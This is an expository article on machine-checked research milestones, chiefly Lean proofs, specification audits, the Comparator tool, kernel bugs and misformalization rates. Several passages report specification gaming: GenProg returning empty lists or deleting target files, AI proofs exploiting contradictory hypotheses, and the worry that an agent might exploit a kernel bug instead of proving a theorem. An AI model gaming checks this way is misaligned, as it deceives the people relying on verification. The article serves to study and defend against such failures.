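# Machine-checkable research milestones and the cost of auditing their specifications

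## What does a machine check settle, and what does it leave to people?

A machine-checkable research milestone is a research goal stated in advance, with a rule that lets a computer decide whether anyone has met it. Examples include proving a given theorem in a form that a proof-checking program accepts, writing a program that passes given tests, and scoring at least 90% on a given benchmark. These milestones are appealing because nobody has to read a successful entry to know that it meets the goal.

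A *machine check* automatically decides whether a piece of work satisfies a written *specification*, which can be a theorem statement with the definitions it uses, a suite of tests, or a metric with its data and scoring code. The check does not test whether the specification captures the intended goal, so someone has to judge that separately in a *specification audit*. In *output review*, by contrast, an expert reads the proof, code or experiment itself. Work that satisfies the specification without meeting the intended goal is a *false pass*.

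Some projects already treat the audit as a separate task. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes how a team used AI agents to turn the proof of a famous theorem about three-dimensional spaces into computer-checkable form. The team split the proof into milestones and kept the final theorem statements separate from the supporting proofs. For each milestone, reviewers compared the definitions, hypotheses and conclusion with the mathematical sources, without needing to retrace how an agent had found the proof. If a statement shared by several milestones needed correction, the team reopened the reviews that depended on it while the others continued.

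### What the machine compares with what

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people write mathematics as code. The most widely used one is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program, the *kernel*, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, and that the steps prove the statement. If a proof of a statement about every whole number passes this check, the result holds for every whole number.

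*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, tells users to distinguish "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean". It then describes increasingly strict checks, from tick marks in the editor to rebuilding an untrusted proof in isolation and comparing what it proves with a trusted copy of the statement. Even for the strictest check, it lists remaining assumptions, including that nobody made an error in the trusted statement or presented it misleadingly. Acceptance also doesn't make a theorem worth having, since Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich pointed out to the Simons Foundation.

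The usual check for software is a test suite, which is a set of inputs, each paired with the right answer or a condition that the answer must meet. The machine runs the program on each input and checks the output against that answer or condition. *Held-out tests* are hidden from whoever writes the program, so the writer cannot tailor the program to them. A program that passes every held-out test can still fail on an untested input. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, a Microsoft Research article on turning what users want into checkable form, notes that testing covers finitely many inputs while a proof covers all possible ones.

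A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric, a formula that turns performance on them into a number. The machine check has two steps. Scoring code computes a score by comparing a system's answers with reference answers or applying some other rule to them. A second party then runs the same system on the same data with the same code and compares the new score with the reported one. A benchmark milestone also needs a threshold, because a score comes in degrees, unlike the yes or no of a proof or a test suite. Reproducing a score exposes an invented or miscalculated figure but not a metric that measures the wrong thing, because the second party uses the same metric.

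### One flaw as a theorem, a test and a score

Suppose the goal is a program that sorts a list of numbers, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. A natural first specification is that the output is in order, meaning that no number comes before a smaller one. A useless program that always returns the empty list satisfies this specification on every input, because an empty list has no numbers that could be out of order.

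In Lean the whole thing takes a few lines:

```lean
def lazySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_in_order (l : List Nat) :
    (lazySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines the program. The theorem states that, for any list `l`, each number in the program's output is less than or equal to every number after it. The proof is the single term at the end, a library fact that the empty list has this property. The theorem is true, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

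The same specification might be written as a test suite, with 1,000 hidden lists and a rule that fails the program if any output is out of order. The lazy program passes all 1,000 tests. Hiding the lists makes no difference, because the flaw is in the rule and the program never reads the lists.

A real example comes from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by making many altered versions and breeding from those that pass the most tests. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a buggy sorting program, with tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes this case and dozens of similar ones.

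For the score, let each of the 1,000 lists hold 11 numbers, which makes 10,000 neighbouring pairs in all, and define

score = 1 − (neighbouring pairs out of order in the outputs ÷ 10,000).

A program that works except for a bug that leaves 200 pairs in the wrong order scores 98%. The useless program scores 100%, and any laboratory that reruns it will get 100% too. This is arguably worse than the other two cases, because a flawed theorem or test only lets the useless program pass, while a flawed score also ranks it above a nearly working one. Anybody who picks the entry with the highest score will pick the wrong one.

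The scoring code and the data count as part of the specification because they can also let a bad program pass. In another GenProg experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched target answers stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues recount that many perfect scores suddenly appeared after one candidate program deleted the target files. With the files gone, the scoring code gave full marks to that program and other candidates, though all of them were still broken.

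The sorting specification can be fixed by adding a second condition, that the output contains the same items as the input, including repeats. F*'s *Case Study*, a quicksort tutorial for another language in which programmers write proofs about code, starts from a specification requiring that the output be in order and that a number appear in the output exactly when it appears in the input. The tutorial calls this a bit weak because lists can contain repeats. Given 2, 1, 2, a program could return 1, 2 and satisfy it. The specification must instead require each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. *Week 9*, a chapter of a programming course taught in Lean, states the same requirement by saying that the output must be a rearrangement of the input.

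Once the specification also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, the lazy program fails all three checks. The theorem would now imply that the empty list is a rearrangement of 3, 1, 2, which is false, so no proof of it exists. The program also fails all 1,000 tests. If the metric gives no credit for an output that is not a rearrangement of its input, the lazy program scores zero and the honest one still scores 98%. The kernel, the test runner and the scoring script worked correctly before and after the repair. A better kernel or another million hidden lists would not have caught the flaw, because it was in the specification.

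Sorting is an easy example because everyone agrees on what it means. Lahiri gives the request "remove duplicates" and the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user wants to keep one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants to remove every number that repeats, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Both readings are sensible and can be specified precisely, so only the user can say which is right.

Experts don't reliably catch the empty-list problem either. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it because the specification doesn't require the result to include every shared element. An automated comparison of the specification with sample inputs and outputs found the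 gap.

### Why people want to steer by milestones

Experts can't read everything that AI systems produce. If they could, a flawed specification would do limited harm, because somebody would open the file and find an empty list. Submissions to arXiv, the server where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before publication, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). AI tools have put in doubt the practical limit on how fast anyone can write papers. arXiv tightened its limits on submissions on 1 October as a stopgap. It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

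On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. Peter Woit, who blogs from Columbia University's mathematics department, described in *Slopocalypse* (2026) how he scrolled through long lists of the papers and tried to read a couple, then realised that the lists covered only a fraction of the total. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mathematicians have limited attention and that so many unexamined papers will leave them unable to pick out the valuable ones. Even a single result can now be too long for people to read. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November runs to 17 million lines of Lean.

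Software has the same problem, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Machine-checked proofs used to take too much work for ordinary programs. Kleppmann cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and whose proof of correctness took 20 person-years and another 200,000 lines. AI systems can now write such proofs. Similarly, in AI safety, Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is especially optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods.

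Miranda's essay *Asking the Right Question* (April 2026) proposes a division of work: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a long proof that most mathematicians could not audit line by line. Once the proof is in Lean, a person has to verify only that the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem. Miranda does not call this trivial, and warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all. But the reader has to consider only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and Miranda expects checking those to take dramatically less effort than checking the proof. Kleppmann expects much the same for software, where writing a specification would still take expertise and careful thought, but far less time than writing the proof by hand.

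Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, grant that the question is short but object that hardly anyone can judge it. They measured ten results that OpenAI had published with Lean proofs in August 2026, and found that the statements made up 0.26% of the code by size. But those statements depended on 218 definitions that OpenAI had supplied instead of taking them from Lean's shared library, and a reader has to compare each one with its standard meaning. For one of the results, that reader must be a specialist in von Neumann algebras, a topic in functional analysis, who also reads Lean fluently and will spend days on another organisation's claim. There are very few such people, and faster AI does not produce more of them. Kallel and El Louadi add that anyone who reads a proof line by line also checks that its statement makes sense, and that this check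 is lost when a machine does the reading. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) had raised an early form of the objection for AI safety research. It borrows a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A client that confused cannot write a sensible specification, and may not notice when the resulting work is wrong. Wentworth's best remedy is for the client to become an expert too.

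## What must a person read before trusting a machine-checked theorem?

The amount a person has to read differs enormously between theorems, so Miranda's optimism about checking statements and Kallel and El Louadi's doubts can both be justified. For the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, a person had to read one line of Lean, which relied on a library that mathematicians had already reviewed. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions that apparently nobody has checked carefully.

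### How Lean reaches a verdict

In Lean a statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is a *term*, an expression that has that type. Take the claim that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything between the name and `:=` is the statement. `P` and `Q` can be any propositions, and `h` is a proof that both hold. The proof term after `:=` pairs the second half of `h` with the first, in that order. The kernel infers that this term has the type `Q ∧ P`, which matches the statement, so it accepts the theorem. Lean would have rejected `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, which pairs the halves in the wrong order.

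People and AI systems usually write long proofs using *tactics*, commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", which Lean turns into a term that may be gigantic. Tactics are complicated programs, and some have bugs. But a faulty tactic can only pass the kernel a bad term, which the kernel should reject, so according to the Lean Language Reference such bugs don't threaten the soundness of the whole system.

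A proof also has to start from something. Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one. Ordinary mathematics uses all of these freely. The trouble is that anybody can add another:

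```lean
axiom trust_me : RiemannHypothesis
theorem done : RiemannHypothesis := trust_me
```

The kernel accepts `done` because `trust_me` has the right type. The command `#print axioms done` exposes the trick by listing every axiom the proof relies on. `#print axioms` also exposes unfinished proofs, because Lean fills any gap that a user marks with the word `sorry` with an axiom named `sorryAx`, which appears in the list.

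Acceptance therefore means that the statement follows from certain axioms, given certain definitions. A reader has to inspect the statement, the definitions it depends on directly or indirectly, and the axioms. The reader can skip the rest, including definitions that appear only inside the proof. A bad one may make the proof clumsy, but it can't change what the theorem means.

### One line of Lean, read closely

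The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another complex number. When the real part of s is greater than 1, its value is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Only one differentiable function extends this sum to every other complex number except s = 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these the trivial zeros because they are easy to find. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

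Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built the theory of this function in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean definitions and theorems that people review before anything goes in. The library's formal version of the hypothesis, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces, fits on one line and has five parts:

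| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not a trivial zero, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

Mathlib names this proposition `RiemannHypothesis` without asserting that it is true. The conclusion in the last row applies to every s that meets all three conditions above it.

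The condition `riemannZeta s = 0` restricts the claim to zeros of the function. The next condition requires that no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1). Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the formula gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the trivial zeros. Without this condition the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero whose real part is not 1/2. A reader who assumed that natural numbers start at 1 would wrongly report that the formula misses −2.

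The condition `s ≠ 1` is there mainly because of how Lean handles functions. At s = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and the extension has no value there either. But a Lean function must return something for every input of the right type, so `riemannZeta 1` is a number with no mathematical significance, which Lean users call a junk value. If that value were 0, then without the condition, 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be false whatever the truth about the actual zeta function.

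The first version of the statement omitted this condition. Loeffler and Stoll recount that the omission came to light through the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg. It was harmless because the junk value is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Since this value is not zero, the versions with and without the condition are equivalent. But that was luck, and nobody could tell from reading the statement. If the junk value had been zero, an AI system could have "disproved" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. With the condition included, readers don't need to work out the junk value.

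Readers need to check the number type even for `1 / 2`, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so `1 / 2` can mean 0. Here the other side is `s.re`, the real part of s, which is a real number, so Lean treats `1 / 2` as a real number too, and it means one half.

That leaves `riemannZeta` itself. Its definition is technical, but a reader can mostly skip it and read two theorems that Mathlib proves about the function instead. One states that the function equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the other that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so the definition gives the right function. Checking a definition this way takes little work, but only if someone has already proved the theorems. Loeffler and Stoll also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem,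 a nineteenth-century result on primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ..., and wrong definitions would probably have hindered the proof.

### Matching the proof to the statement

Suppose someone submits a proof of the Riemann hypothesis whose final theorem looks exactly like Mathlib's version, but somewhere in the submitted files is this line:

```lean
def riemannZeta (_ : ℂ) : ℂ := 1
```

A "zeta function" defined to always return 1 has no zeros, so a claim about all its zeros holds automatically. The proof takes one line, the kernel rightly accepts it, and the list of axioms looks clean. To catch the wrong definition, a reader would have to trace every name in the statement back to its source, which is tedious and easy to get wrong in a library of millions of lines.

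Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, does the tracing automatically. Someone trustworthy writes a *challenge*, a short file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof and imports only definitions that people already trust. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, so malicious code can do no damage, and exports the result as plain data. From that data, it checks that the theorem's statement and every definition the statement depends on match those in the challenge. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones, and replays the proof through the kernel. The fake zeta function would fail because its definition differs from the one in the challenge.

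If Comparator accepts a submission, the statement in the challenge follows from the permitted axioms, assuming that the kernel and Comparator work correctly. The reader can then ignore the submitted files and judge only the challenge and the library it depends on. The Lean Language Reference recommends this level of checking for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

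This arrangement is recent. In December 2025, in the Lean community forum discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) described Comparator as "at best, in beta" and did not know whether anyone used it. Rute wanted it tested hard before it mattered, and wanted challenge files ready for the main open problems. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer imagined a website with a single text box where anyone could paste a supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis and find out what was wrong with it. Less than eleven months later, the community had an actual claim of this kind to check.

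### When the kernel itself is wrong

Comparator's guarantee depends on the kernel being correct. In summer 2026 a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed a bug in Lean's official kernel. The conjecture predicts that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the repair, Ramana Kumar discovered the bug and Kiran Gopinathan reported it. The bug concerned *nested inductive types*, a group of data types that includes trees in which each branching point holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel skipped some of its checks for some of these types, so a malicious program could make it accept a proof of `False`. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same exploit could prove the Collatz conjecture, its negation,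 or anything else. Comparator alone didn't protect against this because it relied on the same kernel.

Nanoda, a separately written kernel in the programming language Rust, did not have the bug. Checking a proof with two kernels protects well against accidents, since a false proof would have to hit a flaw in both. Someone looking for flaws can get past both more easily, because a single file can carry a different exploit for each kernel. Kumar demonstrated this with the bug in the official kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed.

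Lean's developers released the repair on 28 July. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three soundness problems testers had found using AI to attack the kernel, apparently including this one. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that Lean had gone years with very few such bugs, until AI models became good at finding them. Some people also began to worry that an AI agent would look for a kernel bug to avoid having to prove a hard theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

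Developers responded by building more kernels and proving things about them. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) had already presented the first complete alternative to the official kernel, which could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower. By December 2026, a public collection of Lean checkers had 36 entries. In October of that year, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four extra kernels, including nanoda, Lean4Lean and a new one, con-leche. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, this means that con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory already contains one. The proof therefore addresses both programming mistakes in the kernel and doubts about Lean's logic.

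The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which is circular but doesn't look very dangerous. It would do harm only if the proof relied on a bug in the official kernel and the flaw this hid in con-leche let through the particular false theorem that someone cared about. De Moura considers the compiler and supporting software a likelier source of trouble, since they can make a correct checker run incorrectly. The fourth extra kernel, con-ron, addresses this with a Rust version of con-leche, which uses a different compiler.

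### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note alongside 17 million lines of Lean, which was far too much code for anyone to review. Alpöge himself said he was publishing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026).

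Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of checks. These are the main ones that finished on the day of the announcement:

| Check | What it tests | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | The code builds without errors | 16:43 |
| Replaying each file through Lean's kernel | The official kernel accepts every step | about 18:17 |
| Nanoda on the whole exported proof | An independent Rust kernel agrees | 19:05 |
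| Con-leche on the whole exported proof | A kernel with a consistency proof agrees | 21:19 |
| Con-leche's comparison with the challenge | The theorems are the ones in the challenge | 21:19 |
| Lean4Lean on each file | Another independent kernel agrees | about 21:55 |

The proof used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in the build with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical. The checks therefore used the library that people had reviewed, and its zeta function could not have been replaced with another.

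Some checks were unfinished that evening. The con-leche and con-ron versions that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support a kind of data type used in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. Comparator had matched the statements and checked the axioms but was still running its kernels. iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, reported that the Comparator run and Sutherland's replay of the whole export through the official kernel were both still going on 22 November. Given the other results, a failure in either would have been very surprising.

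Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude's involvement would be a serious concern if the evidence were its opinion that the proof was correct. But nanoda and Lean4Lean are separate projects, and Sutherland published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands so that others could repeat the checks. The quickest check takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the library themselves and got the same exported proof.

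On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the declaration. The declaration took its four criteria from Buzzard's post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published nine days earlier. The criteria are that the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. For the last three, the declaration reports the checks people ran and their results. For the first, it reports that experts in Lean and number theory had "carefully vetted" Mathlib's version of the statement. It doesn't name the experts or indicate how long they took.

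In that day, the community wrote a file that isolated the statement, matched the proof against it with two tools, and ran the kernels. People had already audited the specification, bit by bit. Loeffler and Stoll submitted their paper, with the formal statement in it, in March 2025, twenty months before Alpöge's announcement, and the *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* accepted it that June, according to the journal's record. Buzzard and Ellenberg had helped uncover the missing condition. In the December 2025 discussion, Glazer already thought that people had scrutinised this definition thoroughly. Others had also started to build on it, including the American Institute of Mathematics, whose list of formal problems states the Riemann hypothesis by referring to Mathlib's version. Nobody seems to have counted the hours the audit took, and the one-day certification is not an estimate of them.

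It also helped that Alpöge had not written the statement, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* points out. Whoever wrote it could not have shaped it to suit this proof. The library also proves four other theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. This version is labelled "GRH", for generalised Riemann hypothesis, in Sutherland's log, with a warning that the label covers only Dirichlet L-functions, since mathematicians sometimes use the name for broader claims. The software matched all five theorems to the challenge, but the declaration gives assurance only about the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

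### Definitions written for the occasion

Most theorems have no such history. Timothy Chow, another participant in the forum discussion that Rute started, thought an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of a "random" lemma in a preprint matched the original, even with an honest and helpful author. He suggested leaving that problem aside for now and working on the famous conjectures.

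Famous theorems can also require long audits. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof. The statement takes five lines, but most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, so its definitions come from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard estimates on Xena that a reader would need to read about 5,600 lines of these definitions to know what the theorem means, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry that was open when Buzzard wrote, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib before anyone had written any of the proof.

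Comparator can't shorten this reading. It can confirm that the definitions in the proof match those in the challenge, but if an AI system wrote both, a mistake in one will also be in the other.

Buzzard thinks that by far the best evidence for the classification's definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. But a definition that included groups it shouldn't would make the theorem easier to prove, so a proof can't rule out that kind of error. The argument also relies on mathematicians already knowing that the classification is true. A proof of an open conjecture could just as well mean that the formal statement is easier than the real one.

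Sometimes a reader can find a mismatch just by reading the formal statement. Buzzard counted around 38 of OpenAI's October results whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of the papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Anyone who relied on the words "checked in Lean" would have wrongly concluded that the kernel had checked a proof of the conjecture.

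The remedy is to put definitions from other subjects into Mathlib before someone needs them, as Loeffler and Stoll did for the zeta function. This is slow, because each definition needs enough theorems about it to show that it means what people think. In the December 2025 discussion, Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, contained more than 4,000 lines of supplementary material that Mathlib lacked. Yaël Dillies replied that DeepMind was more or less paying for such material to be added to Mathlib. Dillies was then working on random graphs and planar graphs, which come up often in the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, and expected to start moving material into Mathlib later.

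## How often do formal statements say something other than what was meant?

Experts get formal statements wrong fairly often, even when they write them by hand and check one another's work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-month project to state the main results of 50 recent research papers in Lean. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed every statement in depth. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team confirmed and corrected before releasing the dataset.

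A *misformalization* is a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the intended mathematical statement. Audits have put the rate of misformalization at between 4% and more than half. The rates vary partly because the audits covered different material and partly because the auditors disagreed about what counts as wrong.

### How a statement goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to forget a hypothesis. In a 1991 olympiad problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the statement is false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects this example and many others from benchmarks used to test AI provers.

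A formalizer can also drop part of the question. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality occurs. In several versions of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, the Lean statement contains only the inequality, so a prover can get full marks without determining when equality occurs.

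Contradictory hypotheses are worse, because they make a theorem trivially true. Another olympiad problem concerns an infinite sequence of a's and b's that repeats. It uses N for the shortest period, the smallest number of places by which you can shift the sequence and get the same sequence back. One Lean version expressed "shortest" like this:

```lean
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

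In words, the hypothesis is that no number smaller than N is a period of the sequence W. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing, so Lean counts 0 as a period of every sequence. No sequence can satisfy the hypothesis, so any conclusion can be proved from it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print an AI-written proof that uses this contradiction and ignores the actual problem. The fix is to rule out only periods greater than 0 and smaller than N.

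Number types cause a lot of trouble because Lean's arithmetic always has to return something, as with the zeta function's junk value at 1. Natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0, and dividing by 0 gives 0:

```lean
example : (2 - 3 : ℕ) = 0 := rfl
example : (1 / 0 : ℝ) = 0 := div_zero 1
```

FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, has an exercise in which S is the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 and T is the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, T is 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while S is 2, 5, 10 and so on. S is therefore strictly inside T, which is the expected result. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout. When b is 1, 2 or 3, b² − 4b should be negative, but Lean returns 0, so the whole formula gives 5. T no longer contains 1 or 2, so it is strictly inside S and the formal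 statement is false. Using integers would have avoided this.

Division by zero can cause a similar problem. On paper, the equation 1/x = x has exactly two real solutions, 1 and −1, but in Lean 0 is also a solution because 1/0 is defined as 0. A formal claim that 1 and −1 are the only solutions is therefore false unless it includes the condition that x is not 0. Mathematicians usually omit that condition on paper because writing 1/x already implies it.

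A panel of reviewers can miss mistakes in a formal statement. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers judged 47 of 59 Lean translations faithful, but a later check in Lean showed that one of the 47 differed from its source. The source assumed only ordinary convergence, while the translation used Lean's `HasSum`, which for real numbers requires a series to give the same total in whatever order you add the terms. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges in the ordinary sense but fails this stricter condition, so the Lean theorem covered fewer series than the original.

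### Whose mistake was it?

Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, classify misformalizations by how much of the fault lies with the person who wrote the Lean. They describe Google DeepMind's collection of the same name, which the December 2025 forum discussion had already brought up. At the *translation* level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, and the formalizer got it wrong. At the *underspecified* level, the informal statement is accurate but leaves out details. At the *source* level, the informal statement itself is not what its author intended. The three levels divide into six types, and the team sorted all 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed:

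| Level | Type | Typical mistake | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | A bracket in the wrong place | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic | Overlooking how Lean represents an object | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | A wrong quantifier or a dropped hypothesis | 140 |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | A condition that specialists take for granted | 23 |
| Source | Reporting | A typo that spread as people repeated the problem | 15 |
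| Source | Mathematical | A real error in the original | 1 |

A typical semantic error occurred in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. The fix was to require only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

A problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list shows how a formal statement can miss an implicit convention. Given two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, the question is whether some member of one plus some member of the other must be composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers. Green means this for large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N is 1, both sets contain only 1, so the only sum is 2, which is prime, and the answer is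 trivially no.

Source errors also occur in ordinary exercises. One of the 325 problems in the ProverBench benchmark gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy but swaps two of the variables. In the simplest case, the formula gives x = 2 and y = 5. The left side is then 28 and the right side is 40, so even a perfect translation of the problem into Lean would be false.

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. That is fairly good news, since a careful reader can catch them by comparing the Lean with the text. Catching the other kinds requires someone who knows what specialists assume or what the author intended. But these figures count only the errors that people found, and comparing the Lean with the source can't reveal an error in the source, so the true share of source errors is probably higher. Browning and colleagues found that in 7 of the 50 papers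 they examined, all from one of the top journals in mathematics, the printed theorem lacked an assumption and was false without it. Nearly all of these omissions were trivial. One theorem bounds a positive number by a multiple of a logarithm without excluding the case in which the logarithm is 0.

### What the audits found

The number of wrong statements in the Formal Conjectures collection matters because people already use the collection to settle claims. For example, OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of a Millennium Prize problem, targets the collection's statement with only superficial changes.

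Dividing the 291 fixes by the collection's 7,559 statements gives 3.8%, but this isn't an error rate, because it leaves out mistakes nobody has found yet. The ratio also varies between sources. Browning and colleagues describe the same collection as 3,604 statements with 511 merged fixes, which would give 14%. Part of the gap probably comes from the 2,752 of the 7,559 statements that only test definitions or record basic facts about them.

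A random sample is more informative. Firsching and colleagues drew 100 statements from everything except the open problems, and later audited them using the collection's own corrections, manual checks and language models. They found 14 unfaithful statements:

- 7 had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals
- 4 were unprovable
- 3 were weaker than intended, and at most 2 of these had a trivial shortcut.

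The 14% is reported as a lower bound. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 9% to 22%. The sample also included 43 tests and basic facts about definitions. About 98% of such statements in the collection have proofs, so the rate among research-level statements may well be higher.

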